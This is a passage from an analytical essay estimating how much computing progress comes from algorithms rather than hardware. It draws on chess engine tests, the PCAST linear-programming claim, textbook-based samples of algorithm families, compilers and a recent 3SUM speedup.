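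Draws may also explain part of the flattening in Hippke's table. In a 2025 test by the engine tester Stefan Pohl, the engine Torch gained 20 points from 30% more thinking time, which is about 53 points per doubling. Stockfish 8 gained only 28 points from a doubling at what was probably a similar number of positions per move. The two tests used different engines, but they also used different openings, and Pohl's were chosen to reduce draws.

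### Unbalanced openings

Testers brought back decisive games by starting from positions where one side already has an advantage. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so both get the better side once. Two equal engines may each win with the better side and tie. A stronger engine can win with the advantage and draw without it, scoring one and a half points out of two.

A contributor to the forum thread *Opening testing suites efficiency* prepared about 15,000 such positions, each giving one side an advantage of 0.7 to 1.1 pawns, for use once draw rates passed 80%. The Stockfish project later adopted a similar collection, Pohl's UHO. *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening* quotes Stockfish's maintainer, who judged the experience good overall but mentioned one change whose measured gain differed considerably between balanced and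 unbalanced openings.

Some starting positions may be too lopsided to help measure small improvements. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user had two copies of Stockfish play 1,000 games, with one copy allowed to search twice as many positions per move. That copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122, a lead of 105 rating points. But in about a quarter of the openings, it failed to win the pair of games even with double the computation. A successful change to Stockfish typically adds only 0.5 to 2 points, so these openings are of little use for detecting one.

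The final match of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where two engines play 100 games, shows the same trend. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, draws fell from 74 in the final before the early 2022 one to 36 in the early 2026 final. Stockfish won both, but its losses rose from 7 to 23. More lopsided openings would produce both changes without Stockfish getting weaker.

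The way testers count results can matter even more. The site NextChessMove tested a Stockfish version from September 2025 against Stockfish 15 in 488 games. Counting each game separately gave the newer version a lead of 114 points, while scoring each pair of games as a single win, draw or loss gave it a lead of 254. If faster hardware would have added another 60 points over the same period, counted game by game, the algorithmic share of the total gain is 65% with the first figure. Using the second figure would wrongly raise that share to 81%, because it mixes the two ways of counting.

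### Neural networks and recent progress

Stockfish's largest recent step came in August 2020, when a small neural network began to replace the handwritten rules for judging positions. Experts had programmed and tuned those rules using chess concepts, while the network learned from the evaluations of millions of positions. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few pieces, so most of the calculation carries over from one position to the next. Developers first used the design in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

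Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two large tests of NNUE against the handwritten rules. The second used longer games and eight processor threads instead of one.

| Test | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins per loss | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 short games | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 2.8 | 93 |
| 40,000 longer games | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 4.8 | 89 |

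The network won far more games per loss in the second test, but the gain in points was slightly smaller because the proportion of draws rose from 45% to 61%. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports an estimate of 130 points for the full next release, which included the network and related tuning. Stockfish's developers reported a gain of 50 points for the release before that.

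The network's advantage has probably grown since then. In Pohl's 2025 tests, Stockfish was nearly 300 points stronger with a network than with the old rules. At 53 points per doubling of computation, this equals about a 50-fold increase. The comparison with 2020 is rough because Pohl's unbalanced openings also widen rating gaps.

Gains since 2023 have been steady but smaller. These are the developers' figures for recent releases:

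| Release | Date | Compared with | Gain in points | Pairs of games won per pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | Stockfish 15 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | Stockfish 16 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | March 2025 | Stockfish 17 | up to 20 | nearly 2 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | up to 44 | over 3 |

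Stockfish gained at most 90 rating points in the two years from version 17 to version 19, or 45 a year. In 2021, the developers of Stockfish 14 reported gains of about 80 a year over the previous five years. Draws and changes of opening make points from the two periods hard to compare, so the apparent slowdown is uncertain. For example, versions 16 and 19 had similar gains in points, but version 16 won about 12 game pairs for each one it lost, while version 19 won little more than 3.

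Progress between releases is also uneven. In *Stockfish 5 months progress?*, Uski played the August 2025 version against that March's release and found no improvement in 400 games. Another forum member objected that 400 games were too few. With half the games drawn, the margin of error is about 24 points either way. However, Uski also cited two much larger tests with the same result. Stockfish 18 appeared five months later with a redesigned network that accounts for which pieces are under threat.

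Measuring computation at equal strength avoids most of these difficulties with points. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 17 could analyse games at least 6 times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two releases were just over three years apart, so the log rate is about 0.56 a year. If hardware improved at 0.35 a year, the algorithmic share is 62%, almost the same as in Hippke's comparison of versions 3 and 13.

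Neither the points nor this sixfold gain accounts for the computation used to train the network. Stockfish 19's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, scored with a strong network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Nobody could have afforded that much computation in the 1990s. Under Christiano's rule, part of the network's advantage would therefore count as a result of bigger computers.

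## Were the well-documented fields chosen because they progressed steadily?

Researchers seem to have chosen most of the well-documented fields because progress there was easy to measure or unusually fast. Chess is the only one with a record that is both long and fairly steady. Choosing fast fields makes estimates of the algorithmic share too high, though choosing fields with long histories may make them too low.

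### Grace's warning

Grace warned that the best-known algorithms may be those that improved unusually quickly or slowly, so studying well-known cases can give inaccurate estimates of the general pace. Grace expected the errors to be mostly overestimates and advised treating many of these estimates as optimistic.

Two of the six fields in Grace's report show how a field can be selected for its progress. Mixed-integer programming attracted attention after its solvers had become much faster. The records for physics simulation came from people who picked them afterwards to show what better software could do. Grace also focused on areas where improvement was easy to measure.

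Grace addressed this problem by considering why someone had published a record and by preferring tests planned before anyone knew the results. Grace therefore trusted the SAT competitions more than problem sets chosen in hindsight.

Grace thinks a biased sample can still be useful. If a trend holds across a varied set of fields, it probably holds in others too, and an optimistic sample at least shows how fast progress can be. But a sample can show this only if it is known to be optimistic, and some kinds of selection make progress look slower.

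### The dispute over chess

A commenter on Christiano's post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* made nearly the opposite complaint to Grace's. Christiano had chosen chess for its long history, but the commenter argued that a long history implies slow progress, because a field that advances quickly soon solves its problem. On this view, a consistent record is a sign that the field never had a huge breakthrough.

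The commenter saw progress in computer chess as an accumulation of narrow tricks, such as tables of endings and efficient ways of storing positions. In other fields, a single paper might cut the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude, or make an impossible task easy. People knew how to solve some problems from the earliest days of computing, and nearly all later gains on those came from hardware. Fields therefore range from almost purely software-driven to almost purely hardware-driven, and the commenter saw no reason to expect AI to have the same mix as chess.

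Christiano partly agreed. He accepted that progress on board games started early because they have an obvious simple approach, and that people worked on chess for longer than on SAT because they found it more interesting. But he thought these facts made the chess data cleaner without making chess a worse guide to other fields. The main advantage of chess over image classification was that the measure of performance stayed the same, while researchers in image classification moved on to harder and harder tasks.

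Christiano also knew of very few sudden, enormous breakthroughs on problems that anyone already cared about. In the known cases, people had found the breakthrough before the problem mattered. This claim is hard to test, because people may start to care about a problem only once a breakthrough has made it solvable. A milder exception comes from optimisation, where the 1998 release of CPLEX made integer programs more than ten times faster to solve. Companies already depended on such software, but the speedup was far smaller than 20 orders of magnitude.

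Christiano's broader answer was to study several fields, because somebody who learns the facts about many of them should make better predictions than somebody who dismisses each one as atypical. Christiano was willing to pay for similar studies of factoring and of testing whether numbers are prime, and was also interested in fields with breakthroughs. Studying more fields would help with the differences between documented fields, but it won't remove the bias if the same kind of selection affects all of them.

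The chess record is about as regular as the commenter suggested, since AI Impacts found only one notable jump in 34 years of ratings. The claim that chess had no fundamental insights is weaker, because replacing handwritten rules with a neural network helped about as much as a 50-fold increase in computation. Most estimates of algorithms' share of progress in chess are above one half, which is higher than Grace's range for the six fields together. If researchers had picked chess for its slow progress, we might expect its share to be lower than that range.

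### Four reasons for a good record

Grace and the commenter described different reasons why some fields are well documented and others aren't. There are at least four such reasons, and several can apply to the same field.

| Reason the field has a good record | Likely error in the algorithmic share |
|---|---|
| Progress was fast | Too high |
| Progress was smooth | Either direction |
| Progress was easy to measure | Usually too high |
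| The record is long | Usually too low |

The commenter's complaint about consistency is that the fields were selected for smooth progress. Such selection excludes fields that had breakthroughs, which lowers the average rate of progress, and fields that stagnated, which raises it. Suppose that 60% of fields improve steadily, with an algorithmic log rate of 0.20 a year, and that hardware improves at a log rate of 0.40. A study of only the steady fields would give an algorithmic share of 33%.

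If another 20% of fields stand still and the last 20% have breakthroughs that raise their average rate to 0.40, the omissions cancel out and 33% is correct for all fields together. If 30% stand still and only 10% have breakthroughs of that size, the correct share is 29%. If each group makes up 20% of fields but the breakthrough fields average 0.80, the correct share is 41%. Nobody can tell which way the error goes without knowing how common stagnation is. In every case the steady fields give too narrow a range, so a forecaster who relies on them will be overconfident.

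How smooth a field's progress looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. Grace points out that as a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its rating rises in a straight line. Any record that slows down on one scale will speed up on some other scale. Some of chess's reputation for steady progress may therefore come from the rating scale.

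Progress in the other documented fields was not especially smooth. Linear programming stagnated for years before its burst of progress in the late 1980s, and again after 2004. SAT solving improved sharply with clause learning. Researchers selecting for steady progress would probably have left these fields out.

**Measurability** tends to raise the share because people work on what they can measure. Grace's example is voice recognition, where accuracy in one setting is easy to measure, but the range of settings in which a system works well, weighted by how often people need each one, is much harder to measure. If developers concentrate on the measured setting, accuracy there will improve faster than the technology's usefulness.

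A record that begins with the first success leaves out the breakthrough, which has an effect in the other direction. Developers also want their programs to be general, easy to use and simple to maintain, and may sacrifice some speed for these qualities. Grace could not tell how such trade-offs affect the rate of improvement.

**Longevity** lowers the estimated algorithmic share if fast fields finish their problems sooner. Suppose every field can improve by 4 units on a natural log scale, or about 55-fold, before its problem is finished. Half the fields improve at 0.10 a year and last 40 years. The other half improve at 0.40 a year and last 10 years. If new fields of both kinds appear at a constant rate, 80% of the fields active at any given time are slow. The active fields improve at an average of 0.16 a year, compared with 0.25 for all fields that ever started. If hardware improves at 0.40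 a year, the algorithmic share appears to be 29% instead of 38%. A researcher who requires a record of at least 20 years finds only slow fields and gets 20%.

Measuring progress over time requires old programs to survive, as well as old problems. Another participant in the chess thread looked for early champions to test. Cray Blitz won the world computer championship in 1983, but the oldest available version dates from 1989, and one of its authors no longer had the 1983 code. Kaissa, a champion of the 1970s, was available only as a rewrite. Using the 1989 version of Cray Blitz to represent 1983 would leave six years of software progress out of the estimate.

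Christiano also wanted an old engine that would make good use of a much larger computer. This makes sense for a match in which the old engine gets extra computation, but such an engine is probably better suited to modern machines than most of its contemporaries. Using it would make the algorithmic gain look smaller than using a typical old engine would.

### How much selection for speed could matter

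The effect of **speed** is the easiest to estimate. Suppose that algorithmic log rates across all fields follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.20 a year and a standard deviation of 0.15. Hardware improves at 0.40 everywhere, which means that it doubles about every 21 months. If researchers document only the fastest fraction q of fields, the average rate among the documented ones is

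documented average = μ + σ × φ(z) / q

Here μ is the mean of all fields, σ is the standard deviation, z is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For the fastest quarter, z is 0.67 and φ(z)/q is 1.27. The average for the documented fields is therefore 0.20 + 0.15 × 1.27, or 0.39.

| Fields documented | Average algorithmic log rate per year | Algorithmic share |
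|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 33% |
| Fastest half | 0.32 | 44% |
| Fastest quarter | 0.39 | 49% |
| Fastest tenth | 0.46 | 54% |

Documenting only the fastest quarter of fields nearly doubles the average rate and raises the algorithmic share from 33% to 49%. These shares happen to be close to the ends of Grace's range, one third to one half. Selection this strong could therefore make a true share of one third look like one half.

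The result depends mainly on how much fields differ. The fastest quarter's share is only 40% with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 59% with 0.30. The normal distribution is also unrealistic because it implies that algorithms get worse in 9% of fields, although people can always go back to the old program. An exponential distribution, in which most fields are slow and a few are very fast, avoids this problem. With the same mean of 0.20, it gives the fastest quarter a rate of 0.48 and a share of 54%.

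Real selection is probably weaker than in this model, where every documented field improves at 0.30 a year or more. Linear and mixed-integer programming are among the best-documented fields in computing, yet their algorithmic rates between 2001 and 2020 were only 0.11 and 0.20. People also document fields for reasons unrelated to how fast they improve, such as commercial value or public interest. If researchers document the quarter of fields that interest them most, and their interest has a correlation of 0.5 with how fast a field improves, the documented average is 0.30 and the algorithmic share is 42%.

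Choosing fields because they progressed quickly can also create an apparent slowdown. A field's progress in the period that made it famous may have been fast partly because of luck, which doesn't usually last. If luck accounts for half of the variation between fields, the fastest quarter would average 0.39 in the period studied and 0.30 in the next, even though nothing about research had changed. Linear programming fits this pattern, since its algorithms improved much faster during their famous burst than afterwards, but one example isn't enough to tell whether luck was the reason.

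### One production-planning model and a general claim

A widely repeated claim that algorithms have outpaced hardware relied heavily on one test problem. The claim appeared in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report on federal research in computing by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers who advise the US president. In a sidebar titled "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", PCAST claimed that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors "in many areas".

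StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore’s wall* (2011) reproduces the start of PCAST's argument. PCAST mentioned speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics planning, but admitted that improvement in these was difficult to quantify. It then turned to numerical algorithms, where progress could be measured, and gave "just one example", from the optimisation researcher Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, using that year's computers and linear programming methods. By 2003 it took about a minute. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

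Nobody timed an 82-year run. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes what is almost certainly the same test. The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Bixby started the first version of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it was still running more than three weeks later, after Bixby had been to Berlin, Dagstuhl and Amsterdam. These are the times for three versions on that machine:

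| Version | Year | Time | Speed-up since 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 | 1988 | 29.8 days | – |
| CPLEX 5.0 | 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 | 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to account for the slower computers of 1988, gives 82 years. The method was still the original simplex algorithm, so the gain came from better versions of it.

This model's speed-up was about 13 times the 3,300-fold average in Bixby's LP test set. It need not be an extreme outlier, because if speed-ups on individual models have a standard deviation of a factor of 10 around that average, about one model in eight would do at least as well. But an average over many models is a much better basis for a general claim than a single model with an above-average speed-up.

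Another example in Bixby's talk shows that a showcase problem can speed up far more than the average. A supply-chain model took 3,466 seconds with the 1997 version of CPLEX and 0.63 seconds with the 2007 version, a 5,500-fold speed-up if both times come from the same machine. The broad comparisons of CPLEX versions imply an average speed-up of only about 56-fold from 1997 to 2012.

The choice of example matters less on a log scale. Factors of 43,000 and 1,000 give an algorithmic share of 61%, and replacing 43,000 with 3,300 lowers it to 54%. Algorithms still contribute more in both cases, but the 43-to-1 ratio behind "vastly exceeded" is equivalent to a split of about 60 to 40 on the log scale that most studies of progress use.

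Bixby makes a similar comparison for mixed-integer programs. Modern software on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a modern computer. Bixby estimates that algorithms have become over 1.1 million times faster since 1991, so hardware must have become about 2,800 times faster. The algorithmic share is 64%, even though the first combination of software and computer is 400 times faster than the second.

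PCAST also gave a second figure, a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008. This figure closely matches Bixby's result for CPLEX versions up to 2007, and part of that gain came from faster LP methods, so it is not independent evidence. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that PCAST based its conclusion on linear solvers alone, with no guarantee that these are typical.

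The example also stops at a favourable time, in 2003, just before the long pause in LP progress, which had lasted about six years by the time PCAST published its report. If the model had gained nothing more from algorithms between 2003 and 2010, while hardware kept improving at the same rate, the algorithmic share from 1988 to 2010 would be 51% instead of 61%.

The claim became broader as people repeated it. The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes a newspaper article of the same name, in which the computer scientist Edward Lazowska, co-chair of PCAST's working group, said that algorithms made even the gains of Moore's law "look trivial". Lazowska accepted that progress was harder to measure outside numerical work, but pointed to language understanding, speech recognition and computer vision as evidence that the claim held there too. Those fields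 did progress, but faster computers and more data would also have improved their results, so the progress doesn't show how much came from algorithms.

In another version that circulated without any mention of production planning, hardware had made calculation 1,000 times faster over 15 years and algorithms had made it 43,000 times faster. Oddthinking (2012), in *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, traced this claim to the original passage and pointed out that it covered only one limited class of algorithms. PCAST had chosen an example from a field where progress was measurable, and progress in that example was unusually fast. Readers who saw only the two factors couldn't have known either of these things.

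### Equation solvers that reached the limit

Grace cites *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, by Keyes and colleagues (2004), as an example of a report with a motive to highlight fast progress. Its case includes a sequence of ever better methods for solving the equations behind physical simulations. The sequence is good evidence of what algorithms can achieve, but a poor guide to future progress because it ends close to a theoretical limit.

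A typical task is to calculate the electric potential throughout a cube. The program divides the cube into a grid with n points along each side, which gives n³ unknown values. Each value depends on those at neighbouring points.

Gaussian elimination removes one unknown at a time. On this grid, each removal changes up to about n⁴ stored numbers, so the calculation takes about n⁷ operations. Over-relaxation starts with a guess and sweeps through the grid repeatedly, adjusting each value to fit its neighbours and deliberately overshooting a little. Each sweep takes about n³ operations, and about n sweeps are enough. Conjugate gradients, with a suitable preparatory step, reduces the number of sweeps to about √n. Multigrid also corrects the errors on coarser grids, where a correction can cross the cube in a few steps, so the number of sweeps hardly depends on n.

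The table gives the approximate number of operations for a grid with 64 points along each side. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Growth in operations | Operations when n = 64 | Gain over the previous method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion | – |
| Over-relaxation | n⁴ | 17 million | 260,000 |
| Conjugate gradients | n³·⁵ | 2.1 million | 8 |
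| Multigrid | n³ | 260,000 | 8 |

The total gain is a factor of about 17 million, or 24 doublings, 18 of which come from the first improvement. The number of operations multigrid needs already grows in proportion to n³. No method can have a lower rate of growth, because it has to calculate n³ values, so no later method can repeat even the last gain for ever larger grids. Researchers can still reduce the constant factor, for example by using fewer operations in each sweep.

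The algorithmic share therefore depends on when the study ends. Suppose the whole sequence took 40 years and hardware doubled in speed every two years. Algorithms contributed 24 doublings and hardware 20, so the algorithmic share is 55%. If the study continues another 20 years with no further algorithmic gain, the share falls to 44%. In a study covering only those last 20 years, the share would be zero.

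The algorithmic share also depends on the size of the grid. The total gain is n⁴, which is 10,000 for a grid with 10 points a side and a trillion for one with 1,000. Over the same 40 years, the algorithmic share would be 40% for the small grid and 67% for the large one, so somebody who wants to illustrate the power of algorithms can choose a large grid.

The estimate also depends on which algorithm is chosen as the starting point. Removing the unknowns in a cleverer order reduces Gaussian elimination to about n⁶ operations. Starting from that version lowers the gain on the 64-point grid from 17 million-fold to 260,000-fold, and the 40-year share from 55% to 47%.

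Grace attributed only about half of the progress in physics simulation to algorithms, even though the records were picked to show the value of software. This share is at the top of Grace's range for the six fields, as expected if the records were selected for speed, but it is no higher than the estimate for chess. Either the selection added little to the estimate, or an unselected set of simulations would have shown a share well below half.

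## What do samples of algorithms chosen without regard to success show?

Broad samples contain many problems with little progress, so the famous series look like a favourable selection. In the largest sample, nearly half of the problems have gained almost nothing from better algorithms, and the median problem has gained less from them than from hardware, except at enormous input sizes. A small minority of problems have gained so much that the mean gain is far above the median.

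### How Sherry and Thompson built their sample

Sherry and Thompson looked for important problems in textbooks instead of starting from known successes. They identified 11 subfields, such as cryptography, databases and robotics, from the courses at 20 leading computer science programmes. For each subfield they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57 books.

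Sherry and Thompson then grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, both belong to the family of algorithms that sort a list by comparing its items. They found 113 families in the textbooks and traced their history through more than 1,137 research papers. They dropped teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by requiring at least one research paper on each problem.

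A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n, in the worst case. Replacing an algorithm that takes about n² steps with one that takes about n steps counts, but halving the steps at every size doesn't. By this definition, the average family improved only 1.44 times after its first algorithm. The size of an improvement is

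gain = steps of the old algorithm at size n / steps of the new algorithm at size n

The annual rate over t years is gain^(1/t) − 1.

One family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a method that takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Better methods soon reduced this to n² and then n log n, and Kadane reduced it to n in 1982. No algorithm can scale better than that, because it has to read the whole list. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the total gain is a millionfold. If hardware improves at 0.35 natural-log units a year, as in earlier sections, algorithms account for 89% of progress from 1977 to 1982, 48% from 1977 to 2019 and none from 1982 onwards. The early burst that distorts young benchmarks can therefore be even stronger in theory than in practice.

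### How many families improved

Sherry and Thompson calculated rates for 110 of the families at three input sizes and compared them with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017. The last column of the table converts the median rate into an algorithmic share, again using 0.35 a year for hardware.

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware | Algorithmic share at the median rate |
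|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 14% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% | 41% |

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even for large inputs. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year.

In the best-known linear programming series, algorithms improved slightly faster than hardware between 1988 and 2004. Only 30% of algorithm families outpaced hardware at a problem size of one million, so linear programming is well above the median. Algorithms' median share of progress at that size is 29%, slightly below Grace's range of one third to one half. Both comparisons fit the idea that researchers documented fields that progressed faster than usual, though the famous fields are far from the fastest in the sample.

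The average differs from the median. An improvement of 1,000% a year is an 11-fold gain, or a log rate of 2.4. If 14% of families improved at that rate and the rest did not improve, the average log rate would be 0.34 and the algorithmic share 49%. The median is the right measure of what to expect from one randomly chosen problem, but total progress across all problems depends mostly on about 15 families.

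The gains in those families are also partly hypothetical. They mostly come from replacing an algorithm whose number of steps grows exponentially in the input size n with one whose number of steps grows as a power of n. At n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^301 of them, while one that takes n³ needs a billion. Spread over 50 years, this is a gain of about 700,000-fold a year. But nobody could have run the old algorithm at that size. As with optimisation problems that the old solvers couldn't finish, the new algorithm made the problem solvable, so the exact ratio means little.

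### Why the answer depends on input size

As with the grids in physics simulation, an algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly with input size saves more steps on larger inputs. A simple method for finding the closest match to an item in a list checks all n items, while a better one needs about log n steps. This reduces the number of steps 15-fold for 100 items and almost 4 million-fold for 100 million.

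The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only for problem sizes above about 1.06 trillion. Few people need to sort a trillion items, but the relevant size has grown as computers have become able to store and process more data. Faster hardware can therefore increase the measured value of an old algorithmic discovery, much as larger training runs seem to increase the Transformer's advantage.

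### What running-time bounds leave out

Worst-case bounds miss much of the progress seen in solver timings. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of stops. Every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson describe such problems as often infeasible at a size of 100. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, mention an exact solution for 85,900 stops. It took 136 years of processor time and some analysis specific to that route, but the worst-case bound gives no indication that it was possible.

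SAT solving has the same problem. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2^n steps, and no known algorithm solves SAT formulas in general in even 1.99999^n steps, according to *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). Sherry and Thompson count replacing one exponential algorithm with another as no effective improvement, because both are too slow on large inputs in the worst case. Clause learning would count as no improvement under that rule, even though it transformed SAT solving, where real formulas are rarely as hard as the worst case.

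The bounds also leave out constant factors, so they would not capture gains like that of PCAST's production-planning model, which came from better versions of one algorithm. Sherry and Thompson also exclude approximate methods and methods that spread the same work over many processors. Some of the families that appear to have made no progress may therefore have improved a great deal in practice.

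Ignoring constants could also exaggerate progress, if algorithms with slower growth tend to need more steps for each item. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the number of steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The gains were almost identical with and without the constants. Constants may matter more in the families they couldn't check, because complicated algorithms are harder to reconstruct and may have larger constants. For example, the theoretically fastest methods for multiplying matrices have such large constants that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementations.

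### Textbooks also select

Textbook authors choose problems that mattered. Important problems attract more researchers, so they may have improved faster than obscure ones, and the true proportion of slow problems could be higher than half. Textbook authors may also include a problem because it has a clever algorithm worth teaching. But they like simple problems with neat solutions too, and many of those reached their limit long ago.

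Using old textbooks reduces hindsight bias, much as the competitions do for SAT problems. The sample is therefore much better than a list of success stories, although it represents the problems computer scientists teach rather than all the work computers do.

Later studies have extended the sample to 118 families. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, found that in nearly 80% of families, no algorithm since the first had improved how memory use grows with input size. The rest mostly improved faster than the speed or capacity of memory chips. Li and colleagues found that approximate algorithms brought significant gains in about 20% of families. For the travelling salesman problem, one such algorithm finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest and can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. But at any particular input size and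 tolerance for error, approximation gave no noticeable speed-up in 85 to 90% of families.

Both studies still cite the 2021 rates for running time. They also cite research on the share of families that have already reached a proven limit, beyond which the growth in running time can't fall. Rome and colleagues put this share at 64%, and Li and colleagues put it at around half. These limits may help explain why progress slowed after the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families already known.

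### Compilers, a well-documented slow field

A compiler translates the code people write into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler also rearranges the program to make it run faster. It usually keeps the programmer's basic method, so most of its gains are constant factors that don't grow with the size of the input.

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, as a deliberately pessimistic counterpart to Moore's law, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. According to *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001), he assumed that switching on a compiler's optimisations makes a program about four times faster, which is two doublings, and that research on those optimisations had lasted about 36 years.

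Scott tested the factor of four on a standard set of programs. Compiler optimisation made the programs that mostly use whole numbers 3.3 times faster on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times faster. Scott dated the start of compiler research to 1955, 45 years before the test. The figure for scientific programs is less reliable because the optimised and unoptimised versions came from different compilers.

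*Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) calls this kind of test "obvious but wrong" because the gap between optimised and unoptimised code shows how much optimisation helps, but not when the gain arrived. If the compilers of the 1960s already made programs three times faster, optimisation has barely improved since. The paper considers even Proebsting's rate of about 4% a year too high.

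A better test compares old and new compilers on the same machine. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, compared a 2010 version of LLVM, a widely used compiler system, with one from 2020. The test code came from a graphics library, and most of it ran 10 to 20% faster with the newer version. A few parts ran slightly slower, and optimised compilation took more than twice as long. Experts had already tuned the library by hand, which probably left the compiler less to improve.

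*Collective Mind, Part II* (2015) compared versions of another compiler, GCC, from 2006 and 2014. A neural-network program ran only 4% faster with the newer one. Trying at least 100 combinations of settings on the old compiler gave a 27% improvement, so tuning the old version helped this program more than eight years of compiler development did.

| Evidence | Years | Speed-up | Log rate per year | Algorithmic share |
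|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's estimate | 36 | 4 | 0.039 | 10% |
| Scott, whole-number programs | 45 | 3.3 | 0.027 | 7% |
| Scott, scientific programs | 45 | 8.1 | 0.046 | 12% |
| LLVM, 2010 to 2020 | 10 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.009 to 0.018 | 3 to 5% |
| GCC, 2006 to 2014 | 8 | 1.04 | 0.005 | 1% |

The shares again assume that hardware improves at 0.35 a year. The two direct comparisons give the lowest shares, but they cover one library and one program, so they can't establish a rate for compilers in general. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) found clearer improvements in execution time between GCC versions 5 and 14, but compilation took about 42% longer.

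Running time leaves out part of what compilers achieve. Scott cites the computer scientist Bill Pugh's argument that compiler optimisation lets people program in more convenient languages without losing too much speed. Even so, progress in compilers is clearly far below the usual estimates for chess or optimisation solvers.

### The end of a long stagnation

A field that hasn't improved for decades may still improve later, since long pauses are normal even where progress is possible. Sherry and Thompson calculated that a problem whose best algorithm takes n³ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of getting one that takes n². If that rate stayed constant, half of such problems would still lack an n² algorithm after 44 years.

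The 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, had gone longer than most without a major speedup. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps, and decades of research had made it faster only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Many researchers assumed that the exponent of 2 could not fall, and used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

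In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented an algorithm with an exponent of 1.9992. Anthropic's model Claude had discovered the original version, and they simplified and strengthened it. The same approach lowered the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

The algorithm relies on a chain of older results that turn 3SUM into the problem of computing certain entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Ordinary fast multiplication computes every entry, and computing the needed entries one at a time repeats work they could share. The new algorithm starts from a 1982 multiplication method that splits the task into a branching tree of smaller ones, and it follows only the branches that lead to needed entries. Many entries share branches, so the total work falls below n².

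Going by the exponents alone, the algorithm would take only 1.6% fewer steps than the textbook one on a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the steps fell by half. In practice, it would be slower than the textbook algorithm at any realistic size, because it has constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as "enormous".

A count of improved problems would record the result as the first of its kind in the problem's history, while a timing test would show no progress. Sherry and Thompson's own measures would also give conflicting results. Sherry and Thompson count any lower exponent as an improvement, but they round exponents up when they track moves between classes of algorithm, so 1.9992 would still be 2. By their annual rate of improvement, 3SUM would be among the families that had barely improved.

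Other researchers improved on the result within weeks. Majdoddin (2026), in *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions*, used Claude models to lower the exponent to 1.9945. Going by the exponent alone, this would save 11% of the steps for a billion numbers. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a shorter argument with weaker exponents. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, replaced the matrix method with simpler tools and extended the improvement to versions of the problem with five or any larger odd number of terms. This looks like the start of another early period of fast progress, though so far only in theory.

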